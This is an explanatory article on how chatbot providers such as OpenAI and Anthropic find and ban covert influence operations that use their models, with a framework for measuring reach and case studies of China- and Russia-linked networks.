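# How chatbot providers disrupt covert influence operations that use their models

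## What can a chatbot provider see of a covert influence operation?

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. In the best-known one, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans on Facebook and Twitter around the 2016 US election. Much of the work is clerical, such as inventing names and biographies, writing and translating posts, managing many accounts and reporting results to a superior. Chatbots can help with nearly all of this, and operators now use them. Providers are the companies that run chatbots or sell access to the models behind them, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. They search for these operators, ban their accounts and usually share what they found with other companies or the public. A disruption consists of the ban and whatever information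 the provider shares.

Public reporting began in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed that state-linked hackers had used OpenAI's models. On 30 May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five influence operations, including the Chinese network Spamouflage and the Russian network Doppelganger. Anthropic published its first case in spring 2025. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI had reported over 40 networks by October 2025, though that total includes scams and hacking. Anthropic's latest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September 2026 and covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI's latest followed on 8 October, with one Russian and one Iranian case. OpenAI had still not disclosed any operation aimed at the US midterm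 elections in early November, when Myers described its election team at work in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*.

### Deception about the speaker

*The Breakout Scale* (Ben Nimmo, 2020) distinguishes disinformation from influence operations, which people often confuse. Disinformation is the deliberate spreading of false information. An influence operation is an effort to affect public debate or political decisions that relies, at least in part, on covert activity. By this definition, an influence operation doesn't have to make false claims about the world, because the deception concerns who is talking.

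Nimmo has since become OpenAI's chief investigator, and the company's current wording is close to his. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) refers to deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Including "or intentions" makes this slightly broader than Nimmo's wording and harder to apply, because many people who write under their own names don't disclose their motives. At a public event on China-linked cases, Nimmo and his colleague Albert Zhang narrowed it again, saying that OpenAI looks for deceptive behaviour and hidden coordination and leaves legitimate political debate alone.

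Whether a post is true is a poor test of whether it belongs to a covert influence operation. In a June 2026 report, OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users, probably in China, who had written posts against American data centres in the voices of invented Americans. Some of the posts drew on real residents' worries, such as the price of electricity, and a resident who makes the same complaint under her own name is doing nothing wrong. A second group of accounts in the report supported claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI, which was itself the target, calls those claims entirely false. Both groups count as covert influence operations because they concealed who was behind them.

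In the Russian case of October 2026, the operators controlled a front organisation (an apparently independent body that an operation secretly runs) called the Social Research Center. It had employees in Latin America who interviewed experts and wrote original reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI believes that these employees did their research in good faith and did not know who they were working for. Some of the research may have been sound.

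Open propaganda falls outside the definition because readers can find out who is speaking. Sputnik is a Kremlin outlet, however misleading any one of its articles. Paid political advertising falls outside it for the same reason. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project counted close to 300 AI-made ads, backed by over $187 million, before the November 2026 midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One ad, from Ken Paxton's campaign, showed his Democratic opponent defacing a Bible with a crayon. The scene was invented, but voters knew who was responsible for the ad. Ordinary spam hides its sender, but it also falls outside the definition because the sender is after clicks or money. Spam and influence operations can be hard to tell apart. Spamouflage is named for the spam it posted between political items, which Nimmo and his co-investigators took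 for camouflage.

### The stages of an operation and who can observe them

Web hosts and platforms also handle an operation's material, and they and the chatbot provider each hold a different part of the evidence. A web host stores a site's files and serves them to visitors. A platform is the social media or publishing service where posts appear, such as X, Facebook or Telegram.

| Stage | Provider | Web host | Social platform |
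|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requests for research, target lists and slogans | Nothing until someone orders a site | Little or nothing |
| Making personas | Prompts for names, biographies and pictures | Customer and payment details for any new site | Sign-ups, with connection data and profile pictures |
| Writing | The instructions, their language, every draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Posting | At most, requests for code that logs in or posts | The finished pages and the time of upload | The posts, their timing and the accounts behind them |
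| Amplifying | Batches of replies and comments | Visitor numbers and incoming links | Who liked, shared and replied, and signs of whether they are real |
| Reporting to a boss or client | The report as the operator words it, with any links and figures he pastes in | Nothing | Nothing |

A provider can see an operator's planning and writing only when the operator uses its chatbot for them. If the operator plans in a meeting and writes by hand, the provider sees neither.

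The data centre campaign provides examples for most of the rows. Its operators needed personas, meaning invented identities with a name, a picture and a history, and text to go with them. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) reports that they wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for posts in English and Chinese in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. A platform would have received the finished English post but not the Chinese instructions.

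For the posting stage, the operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms at once. They also gave it routine tasks, such as extracting usernames, adding X or YouTube links before them and formatting the results for a worksheet. For amplification, they used fake personas of US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States, a tactic that OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes as apparently new. They also had the chatbot write and polish their work reports, some of which dealt with how to avoid detection. An investigator who finds a worksheet of account links and a report on security measures in the same ChatGPT account can see much of the operation.

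A case in Malaysia shows more about how an operation is planned. Anthropic attributes it to an overseas entity, believed to be in Turkey, that sold political influence as a service. According to CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign*, the entity used Claude to build a system that profiled voters constituency by constituency from census and electoral data. X could see the roughly 1,000 fake accounts that came out of this project but not the voter files.

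### Why the provider sees early and then loses sight

Operators generate text before they post it, so a provider that reads the right prompts can learn of a campaign before it has an audience. To get a usable answer, the operator also has to tell the chatbot whom to impersonate, for which readers and for what purpose, all of which the platform that hosts the posts has to infer from behaviour. OpenAI staff examine election-related prompts that automated systems have flagged, and the company notifies a platform when it finds material meant for that platform. Nimmo told Myers that the aim is to catch operations "before they have a chance to gain traction".

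A provider can also connect material that looks unrelated to outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic described a network of around 70 fake news sites about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with at least 318 articles, and attributed it to a French advertising agency. The sites looked like separate outlets to readers. Hobab Watukalusu, a fact-checker in Kinshasa, says in Global Voices' *Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed* (2026) that his team had not grasped the full extent of the operation before Anthropic published. His colleagues were covering a war with unreliable electricity and costly internet access. A web host would also have struggled to connect the sites unless it hosted all of them.

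Once the operator copies the text out of the chat window, the provider has no further record of it. OpenAI conceded in its first influence report that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. Its investigators, like outsiders, have to search the open internet for a match, and they sometimes find one. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a case in which six tweets, each from a different X account, matched a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated. Searching works well for short comments that the operator pastes unchanged. Heavy editing, or a second round of translation elsewhere, would make a match much harder to find.

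Operators also spread their work over several tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that made its videos with other companies' AI products, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says an operator may use different models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the operation. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may see nothing. The public learned how John Mark Dougan, an American in Russia who makes pro-Russian propaganda, works from a leak of his files. The files contained prompts to both Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, and in one prompt, according to Cybernews' *Leak reveals how former US marine tried to trick Claude*, he said he produced 43,000 articles a month.

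A ban also doesn't remove anything that is already online. After OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts of one China-origin network, part of the network kept posting on X, where the Philippine news site Philstar.com found it independently. Only X could shut those accounts. Platforms do suspend accounts, but what they disclose may not help anyone connect a network's social media accounts to its chatbot accounts. X announced on 14 October 2026 that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts with suspected links to China, Russia and Iran, but Yang notes in *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran* that the company released neither its evidence nor a breakdown by country.

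The provider sees more of an operation if the operator returns to the chatbot to write up the results. In the Russian case of October 2026, these write-ups were most of what OpenAI saw. The operators hid their location behind VPNs (services that route a connection through another country), because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most instances OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Reports to a superior contain many names and dates, but they are an employee's account of his own success. CNA reported that these operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate everything they claimed.

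A provider may not recognise a covert operation's requests when it sees them. A request to translate a text, modify some code or set up a website may be innocent or abusive depending on context, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that a meaningful share of threat activity falls in this grey zone. Looking only at political chats does not narrow the search much. Anthropic found that 5.75% of Claude.ai chats touch on politics or social issues, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), and ChatGPT has about a billion users. If a similar share of ChatGPT's chats touched on these subjects, there would be far too many for people to read.

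Providers also ban accounts by mistake. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI deactivated the account of Real America's Voice, a conservative television network, for "Election Interference", then restored it and apologised. RedState's *So It Begins* (2026), an article in a partisan conservative outlet, reports the network's account that its staff had used ChatGPT for script research, graphics and coding. What triggered the ban is not public. OpenAI's usage policies also restrict political campaigning and lobbying, so a ban over political activity does not necessarily mean that OpenAI found a covert operation.

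### The Breakout Scale

A provider's own data cover only what happens in its chatbot, so it has to judge an operation's reach from public evidence. Nimmo explains why view counts, the obvious measure, are misleading. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content. That figure left out every other platform, and it did not show how much of the traffic came from fake accounts or how often any one person had seen the material.

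His alternative, which Brookings published in September 2020 and which OpenAI has used since its report of May 2024, tracks where a message travels. It starts from the insertion point, the community or person among whom the operators first plant the message. A breakout is the moment when people outside the operation carry it to a new audience. The scale has six categories:

1. The operation stays on one platform and in one community. In 2017 a Polish operation on Twitter produced 15,000 tweets within minutes and was back to zero within a couple of hours.
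2. It either spreads to new communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading on any. Spamouflage, at the time Nimmo wrote, had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and reactions came only from its own network.
3. It spreads to new communities on several platforms but stays out of the mainstream media. The QAnon conspiracy theory was at this stage before newspapers picked it up.
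4. Mainstream media carry it. Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup that an Iranian operation had planted on a fake website.
5. A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it. The musician Roger Waters called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake, a claim that the Kremlin and the Assad government had spread.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. In 2016 Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee, and the leaks that followed led its chairwoman to resign.

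Hostile coverage counts towards Category Four, since even a debunking can spread the message to people who hadn't seen it. A rating describes an operation at one point in time. The Internet Research Agency was on many platforms with little breakout in September 2014, had reached policy impact by late 2016, and had fallen to limited breakout on a single platform in October 2019.

The categories rank potential impact and don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate, for example, and still lose the argument. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but works less well for those that don't depend on wide exposure. An operation that targets a few officials by private email could succeed completely and still rank near the bottom of the scale.

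The scale depends on what investigators can find in public, so missing an account on a smaller forum, or an article in a language nobody searched, can only make the rating too low. An early ban by the provider can also keep the rating low, so a low category could mean that the operation was ineffective or that it had only just begun. Anthropic says it stopped the Malaysian operation without evidence of breakout into real communities, but CNA reports that Anthropic gave no start date for the operation.

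## How have China-linked networks used chatbots?

Since May 2024, OpenAI has traced more than half a dozen clusters of ChatGPT accounts to China, with varying confidence. A cluster is a set of accounts that investigators believe the same people run. The first belonged to Spamouflage, an operation that was already several years old.

### Spamouflage

Spamouflage became publicly known in 2019. Its fake accounts praise China and attack critics of the Chinese government, many of whom live in the diaspora, but very little of what they post has reached real people. The accounts have sometimes targeted companies too. In 2022, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they attacked Lynas Rare Earths over its plan for a processing plant in Texas. They later attacked a Canadian and an American company that had announced new rare-earth production.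 The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, and Mandiant, a security firm, both concluded that the accounts were trying to hurt competitors of China's rare-earths industry.

Meta attributed Spamouflage to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". The FBI attributed some of Spamouflage's social media activity to a unit of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the Chinese police. The FBI's attribution doesn't cover the rest of the activity, and several offices or contractors could be running different parts of what researchers call Spamouflage.

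OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), the full report behind the May 2024 announcement, cites both attributions and adds a few hints. One small group of accounts wrote favourable comments in Chinese about a visit by China's minister of public security to Uzbekistan. Researchers had not seen Spamouflage cover this topic before, and the choice fits the FBI's view. One operator had ChatGPT complete what looked like a test assignment for Communist Party members, and another researched camera lenses, apparently for personal use.

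The few accounts OpenAI had banned used ChatGPT for several kinds of work. Most of the text they generated was in Chinese, with some in English, Japanese and Korean. In late 2023 the operators generated articles that accused Japan of polluting the Pacific with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant, and OpenAI found these on Medium, Blogspot and the Japanese blogging site Ameblo. In April 2024 they generated English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who once taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School. One X account posted the first comment and other accounts posted the rest as replies. All ten replies in the thread OpenAI reproduced came from Spamouflage accounts.

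The operators also used ChatGPT to summarise posts by critics of the Chinese government, assess the sentiment of large numbers of posts, and learn how to apply for developer accounts on social media. In 2023 they used it to debug code for the visual theme of Revealscum, a website that published personal information about Chinese people abroad and labelled them traitors. ChatGPT wrote none of the site's text. The site was probably the most harmful part of the case for the people it named, but the request for help with its code would have looked like ordinary web design.

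AI text made up a minority of what Spamouflage posted. Many of the accounts that posted ChatGPT's comments posted more material that people seemed to have written in unidiomatic English, both before and after the AI comments. The operators had added a chatbot to their existing routine.

### Articles in Latin American newspapers

In OpenAI's next China-linked influence case, Sponsored Discontent, the same accounts generated short comments against Cai Xia and long articles in Spanish. X accounts posing as people from India or the United States posted the comments. The comments resembled Spamouflage's, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) says that investigators who had seen only the comments might have attributed the accounts to that network.

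The operators took publicly available Chinese-language articles and asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to translate and expand them. News sites in Latin America often published the results on the same day. The articles covered American failings such as homelessness, fentanyl, political violence and sexism, and criticised both main US parties. OpenAI listed 19 published articles that matched text from the operators' accounts. Fourteen had appeared on Peruvian sites, including those of *La República* and *El Popular*, and the others on sites in Mexico, Ecuador and Spain. The operators were especially active before Peru hosted the 2024 summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

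Paying for publication probably explains some of this success. One article was labelled "patrocinado" (sponsored), and the operators had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. Buying newspaper space lets an operator reach readers without a network of fake accounts, but the articles still have to be in passable Spanish, which ChatGPT supplied.

OpenAI called the accounts "likely China-origin". Their operators wrote prompts in Chinese and worked mainland Chinese office hours. Nearly all the sites credited the articles to the same person, and some linked that person to Jilin Yousen Culture Communication, which OpenAI believes to be a Chinese company. OpenAI did not identify a client or a government body behind the company. Bylines that named the company made the articles less covert than the comments on X, because readers could have looked it up. OpenAI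 had not previously seen a Chinese influence actor place long articles in mainstream Latin American media.

### Posts that came with their own replies

In June 2025 OpenAI reported on a cluster it named Sneer Review, whose operators wrote both sides of a conversation. A main account, often created for that single post, published a comment or a video, and other accounts replied with comments from the same ChatGPT users. The exchange looked like a discussion among strangers.

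Their largest effort of this kind targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. A TikTok account and a Facebook page published a video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI found that the operators had generated 220 comments about the video in English and Urdu. TikTok displayed 199 comments under it, so the operators probably posted most of them.

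Spamouflage had already staged a thread about Cai Xia in this way, but with ten replies. The operators of Sneer Review worked mainly on TikTok and X, with some posts on Reddit, Facebook and web forums. They also used the method against Reversed Front, a game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party that centres on Taiwan. They generated dozens of critical comments in Chinese and then a long article, which they posted on a forum. The article claimed that the game had met with a widespread backlash, at least part of which the operators had created themselves. When the US government closed its foreign aid agency, USAID, they generated comments for and against the closure.

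The same accounts had ChatGPT draft a performance review of the operation. It listed timelines, target platforms and maintenance tasks, starting with logging into each account and checking its activity. The procedures it described closely matched what OpenAI's investigators saw on the platforms.

OpenAI had less success identifying the employer. One user claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, a claim OpenAI could not verify. The accounts also generated an essay, in the style of an official police document, on how public security staff should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. The Propaganda Department belongs to the Communist Party and public security is the police, so the two clues point to different employers. OpenAI described the activity only as "likely China-origin".

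OpenAI's June 2025 report also described a cluster called Uncle Spam, which it labeled "China-origin" rather than "likely" China-origin. Meta, which had described the same actor in 2022, supplied the lead. The operators targeted American politics, generating posts for and against tariffs, often in the same session, and publishing them on X and Bluesky. They also posed as US veterans who opposed the Trump administration and had ChatGPT design a logo for one such account, "Veterans for Justice". OpenAI thinks they wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than promote a position of their own.

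The operators of Uncle Spam also asked ChatGPT when to post for the largest audience. In 2022 Meta noticed that the network tended to post during the Chinese working day, when most Americans are asleep, so the operators may have learned from being exposed. They also asked for code to extract real people's profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for guidance on analysing the profiles for personal characteristics and organisational ties.

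A third case in the same report, VAGue Focus, falls between an influence operation and espionage. Its operators, again "likely China-origin", posed on X as journalists and geopolitical analysts at invented or dubious firms. They used ChatGPT to translate messages that offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about US economic policy, as well as offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI could not determine whether anyone received or answered the offers.

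### Disputes closer to China

Nine-emdash Line, an operation OpenAI reported in October 2025, targeted China's neighbours more than the United States. The name combines the "nine-dash line", which China uses to claim most of the South China Sea, with the em dashes that revealed the text was AI-generated. The operators generated English posts alleging that Vietnam had damaged the environment in the South China Sea, and others accusing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs and manipulating elections. A smaller share of the English posts concerned American issues such as fentanyl. The operators also generated large sets of Cantonese comments against Hong Kong's pro-democracy figures, including Jimmy Lai, Nathan Law and Agnes Chow.

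Most of the output appeared on X, and some of it on Instagram and TikTok. The posts about Marcos and drugs paired captions written by ChatGPT with a video that OpenAI's models had not made. The Philippine government had already denounced the video as a deepfake or a digital alteration.

The operators described in OpenAI's *Operation "Nine-emdash Line"* (2025) asked ChatGPT how to grow an audience, including how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people to post under #MyImmigrantStory, a hashtag that real people had used widely for years. The report calls this request novel. ChatGPT suggested ideas, wrote a script and recommended music and pictures, and OpenAI found the finished post on TikTok. The operators also asked for lists of common Tibetan names, which other operators had used for fake accounts.

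In Hong Kong, the operators staged an argument between two of their own accounts. One accused Jimmy Lai and another activist, Jeffrey Ngo, of hiding behind asylum claims, and the other praised the two men's courage in a reply written by ChatGPT. OpenAI calls this unusual and doesn't explain it. The operators may have been trying to make the thread look more natural.

The attribution here is less firm than for Uncle Spam. OpenAI says that the operation came from China but describes the ChatGPT accounts as "potentially affiliated" with it. The X accounts resembled Spamouflage, with similar stock profile photos and default usernames, and some of their videos had appeared in an earlier operation that ASPI studied. OpenAI found no technical link to Spamouflage, and the similarities don't prove one, because anyone can copy a video or a hashtag.

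### Posing as Americans in 2026

The operators of Data Center Bandwagon, one of two clusters that OpenAI reported in June 2026, asked ChatGPT for comic strips about an American grid operator's capacity auction, in which power plants bid for payments to be available when demand is highest. The comics drew on a report in a real regional newspaper. The accompanying comments blamed rising prices on data centres and AI and argued that ordinary households ended up paying. Fake X accounts posted the comics and comments with links to real news stories. One of their hashtags was #datacentersuccess, even though the campaign opposed data centres.

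China-linked operators posed as immigrants, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, to encourage an influencer, a former Chinese police officer who lives in the US. Their messages urged him to speak about American policy failures. He was a real person with his own views, and the invented fans were meant to make him think an audience wanted to hear more of those views.

The cluster also targeted Chinese people abroad. The operators asked ChatGPT for public information about Li Ying, a dissident who posts as "Teacher Li", and for short insults to direct at his team's X account. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

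One of the work reports that the operators had ChatGPT polish was a plan for Facebook. They would first build personas through lifestyle and professional content, and have the accounts interact so that their activity would look spontaneous. They would then combine these posts with paid Facebook advertising, test topics and formats in rounds, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. Apart from the backup accounts, a marketing agency might write a similar plan. All the posts that OpenAI reproduces from the campaign come from X, so it is unclear how much of the Facebook plan the operators carried out.

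OpenAI says the operators likely worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. This is its most specific account of an organisation behind any of these clusters, though it names neither the company nor the province.

The second cluster, Tech and Tariffs, dealt with US-China rivalry. The operators generated short English comments and cartoons that portrayed US tariffs and technology policy as a bid for dominance, and X accounts posted them. The operators told ChatGPT to show only President Trump in the cartoons and to leave out Xi Jinping and any image of China. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) gives no reason for the instruction. They may have wanted to hide the cartoons' origin, since a cartoon of Trump alone could come from an American or anyone else with a grievance about tariffs, while a flattering Xi beside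 him would suggest a Chinese source. They may also have been protecting themselves, as a caricature of Xi could get a Chinese employee into trouble.

They also asked for text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters that Taiwanese readers use. Large batches of Chinese comments attacked the US and Israel, repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish money and public opinion, and harassed dissidents. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", the usual Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

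The wording of the prompts suggested a link to the police. Users asked for assessments of "public opinion risk" around protests, petitioners, crowd movements in Shanghai and police incidents. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were likely supporting work in the interests of the Communist Party, but it could not establish which institution employed the operators.

OpenAI also connected this cluster to the X accounts that spread the claims about compromised ChatGPT data, although none of those accounts appears to have posted text from OpenAI's models. They reposted material from the Tech and Tariffs accounts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. A shared operator is therefore likely, but it is also possible that two teams boosted each other's work. OpenAI is more cautious about a link to Nine-emdash Line. The X account that posted the Trump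 cartoon had also shared images of Marcos from that operation, but OpenAI says this overlap is not enough to connect the two conclusively.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

China-linked operators came to use ChatGPT for more kinds of work. In 2024, Spamouflage used it to write comments and articles, summarise posts and fix code. By 2026, operators were also using it to edit internal reports, automate logins and outline new systems. Some of this growth may reflect what OpenAI chose to publish, since the early case was based on a small number of accounts and other operators may already have been making such requests. But operators used it to draft paperwork in Sneer Review and in both of the 2026 clusters.

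Requests for help with monitoring people also became more ambitious. Spamouflage asked for summaries of critics' posts. In February 2025 OpenAI described a separate set of accounts, Peer Review, whose operators wrote sales pitches for a tool that they claimed sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. Tech and Tariffs users then asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but nothing on how to collect it.

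Anthropic has found similar work on Claude. The advocacy group Human Rights in China reports that operators aligned with the Chinese government used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organisations and Falun Gong practitioners (HRIC, 2026). They collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings. Operators need to know who someone is and where that person posts before they can harass them, although collecting this information is not an influence operation by itself.

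The networks changed their treatment of the United States more than that of any other target, as operators paid closer attention to what Americans were already arguing about. In 2024, Spamouflage's complaints included the abuse of Native Americans and the American exposure of a Chinese hacking group, subjects a foreign government might raise openly. Later clusters posed as Americans and discussed tariffs, veterans' grievances and electricity bills. Researchers had caught Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters before the 2024 presidential election, so the impersonation was not new.

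Almost all of the networks targeted critics of Beijing. Spamouflage and Sponsored Discontent went after Cai Xia, Sneer Review after Baloch, Nine-emdash Line after Hong Kong activists, and both 2026 clusters after dissidents abroad. Only Uncle Spam appears to have been purely about American politics. Darren Linvill, who studies these networks at Clemson University, thinks Spamouflage is better at silencing people than at persuading them. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) quotes him calling it "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". Poor English matters less for harassment than for persuasion, because a dissident who receives a hundred insults may well stop posting even if every insult is clumsy.

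It is less clear whether the organisation behind this work changed. The attributions of 2023 and 2024 pointed to the police. Sponsored Discontent was linked to a company through its bylines, and Data Center Bandwagon to a contractor with government clients. But police vocabulary appeared again in Tech and Tariffs, and in February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had tried to discredit Japan's prime minister. This was part of operations that Nimmo called "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Police units and private contractors may both have done this work from the start, and OpenAI may only later have caught a contractor whose files described its clients.

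Most of these networks still struggled to find an audience, with the Latin American articles as the main exception. On 30 October 2026 Graphika, a New York firm that tracks online networks, reported that accounts linked to Spamouflage were again posing as US voters before the midterms, with tactics very close to those of 2024. One account with over 200,000 followers had presented itself as a Philippine culture blog before it began posting pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold or lost it. The Chinese embassy in Washington denies that China interferes in US elections. Tang does not say which AI tools, if any, these accounts used.

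Chinese operators may also be doing much of their AI work where OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see it. OpenAI says it doesn't know why the 2026 clusters used an American chatbot, given that the Chinese strategy it described in February 2026 emphasised running Chinese open-weight models on local machines. In The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, US officials and security researchers describe a state-backed Chinese campaign of this kind, in which agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) used open-weight Chinese models to open fake accounts and post from them with little human involvement. The officials spoke anonymously.

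Research on Taiwan's local elections in late 2026 also points to activity that the providers' reports don't cover. Republic World's *China Using AI-Generated Social Media Personas To Influence Taiwan Elections* reports that Vanderbilt University and the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab found accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities before introducing pro-Beijing messages. Some published AI-generated pictures on Instagram for months before posting about politics on Threads. The Facebook plan from Data Center Bandwagon recommended the same slow start. Other accounts the researchers found posted only during business hours, which suggests that people still ran them.

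## How have Russia-linked and Iran-linked networks used chatbots?

Spamouflage worked mainly through fake accounts, but Doppelganger, the best known of the Russian operations that have used ChatGPT, also runs fake news websites. Doppelganger was about two years old when OpenAI reported banning its ChatGPT accounts in May 2024.

### Doppelganger

On an afternoon in late June 2024, hundreds of fake X accounts began posting a link to a fake article attributed to the German weekly *Der Spiegel*, according to CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024). The article's supposed author complained that the government had frozen pensions to pay for weapons for Ukraine.

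Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues exposed the operation in 2022 for EU DisinfoLab, a research group, and named it Doppelganger after its cloned websites. The operators bought dozens of domain names resembling those of real news outlets, copied the outlets' designs and filled the copies with their own articles, videos and polls. They had cloned at least 17 outlets when the操作 was exposed, including *Bild*, *The Guardian* and Italy's Ansa. Fake social media accounts sent readers to the copies.

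Some copies had the original site's cookie notice and working links to genuine pages, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024). The Treasury attributes the work to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. On 20 March 2024 it sanctioned both companies along with Ilya Gambashidze, the agency's founder, and Nikolai Tupikin, Structura's owner. Britain sanctioned the same companies and men that October, together with a third firm, ANO Dialog, and the agency's project director, Andrey Perla. The Treasury had counted over 60 sites that imitated news organisations. The UK government's *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors* reports at least 120, but that figure includes copies of government websites.

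The UK has since sanctioned ordinary staff at the Social Design Agency, adding 49 employees on 11 May 2026. According to *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*, it has now sanctioned 63 of the agency's staff in addition to Gambashidze, Tupikin and Perla. Doppelganger's operators thus used ChatGPT in addition to a sizeable workforce.

OpenAI found four clusters of accounts working for Doppelganger. Each had its own tasks, which fits an operation with several specialised teams:

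- The first wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and 9GAG, a site where people share memes.
- The second translated Russian articles into English and French for RRN, one of the operation's own news brands, and wrote short comments about them.
- The third wrote and corrected French articles for another Doppelganger site.
- The fourth took material from a German-language site called Grenzezank and had ChatGPT turn it into posts for a Facebook group and page of the same name.

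The operators also had the models write headlines, according to OpenAI's announcement. None of these tasks involved cloning a newspaper, and the operation seems to have invented the brands of the sites that published the articles. Even so, *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), a study by the security company DomainTools, describes the RRN family of sites as the hub through which the network coordinates its messages.

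ChatGPT had no visible part in the several steps that led a reader from a comment to an article. An X account that typically made only one or two posts would publish a comment with an apparently random link, such as one to a domain about solar panels. The link redirected to a Doppelganger site, which let in only visitors with an internet address in the target country. The operators sometimes set this filter wrongly, so some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors in France. The network also needed hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Deutschland im Fokus der pro-russischen Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“* (2024).

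On 9GAG, three to five accounts replied to each of the operation's posts, usually with something like "hahaha" or "lol". One account captioned a collage of news footage from Gaza with a fluent but unrelated ChatGPT comment about Ukraine and the US border, and posted it in the site's channel for motor vehicles. The post received 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes, and users with much older accounts called out the fakes.

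ChatGPT refused to draw cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia. The wider operation continued after the bans. In a November report, CeMAS (2024), a German research organisation, described it as still active in German-speaking countries, mainly on Facebook and X.

### Bad Grammar

The other Russian operation in OpenAI's May 2024 report was much cruder. OpenAI named it Bad Grammar, partly for its ungrammatical English, which the operators presumably wrote themselves. Nobody had reported on it before, and OpenAI linked it only to "individuals from Russia", without naming an employer.

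Bad Grammar's operators commented on other people's Telegram channels and had no websites. They first used ChatGPT to debug code for a bot that would post on Telegram automatically. They then asked it to write replies in Russian or English to particular Telegram posts, and at least a dozen accounts posted those replies.

The operators asked for English replies in the voices of invented Americans with different backgrounds and political leanings. Two of these personas sometimes took opposite sides under the same post. Many replies used a current news story, or a complaint about immigration or the economy, to argue that the US should stop supporting Ukraine. For the Russian replies, the operators usually gave a theme instead of a persona, and the comments typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024 and the detention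 of four Tajik nationals, new accounts appeared, calling for unity between Tajiks and Russians. Operators can easily make this kind of switch with a chatbot because they only have to change the theme.

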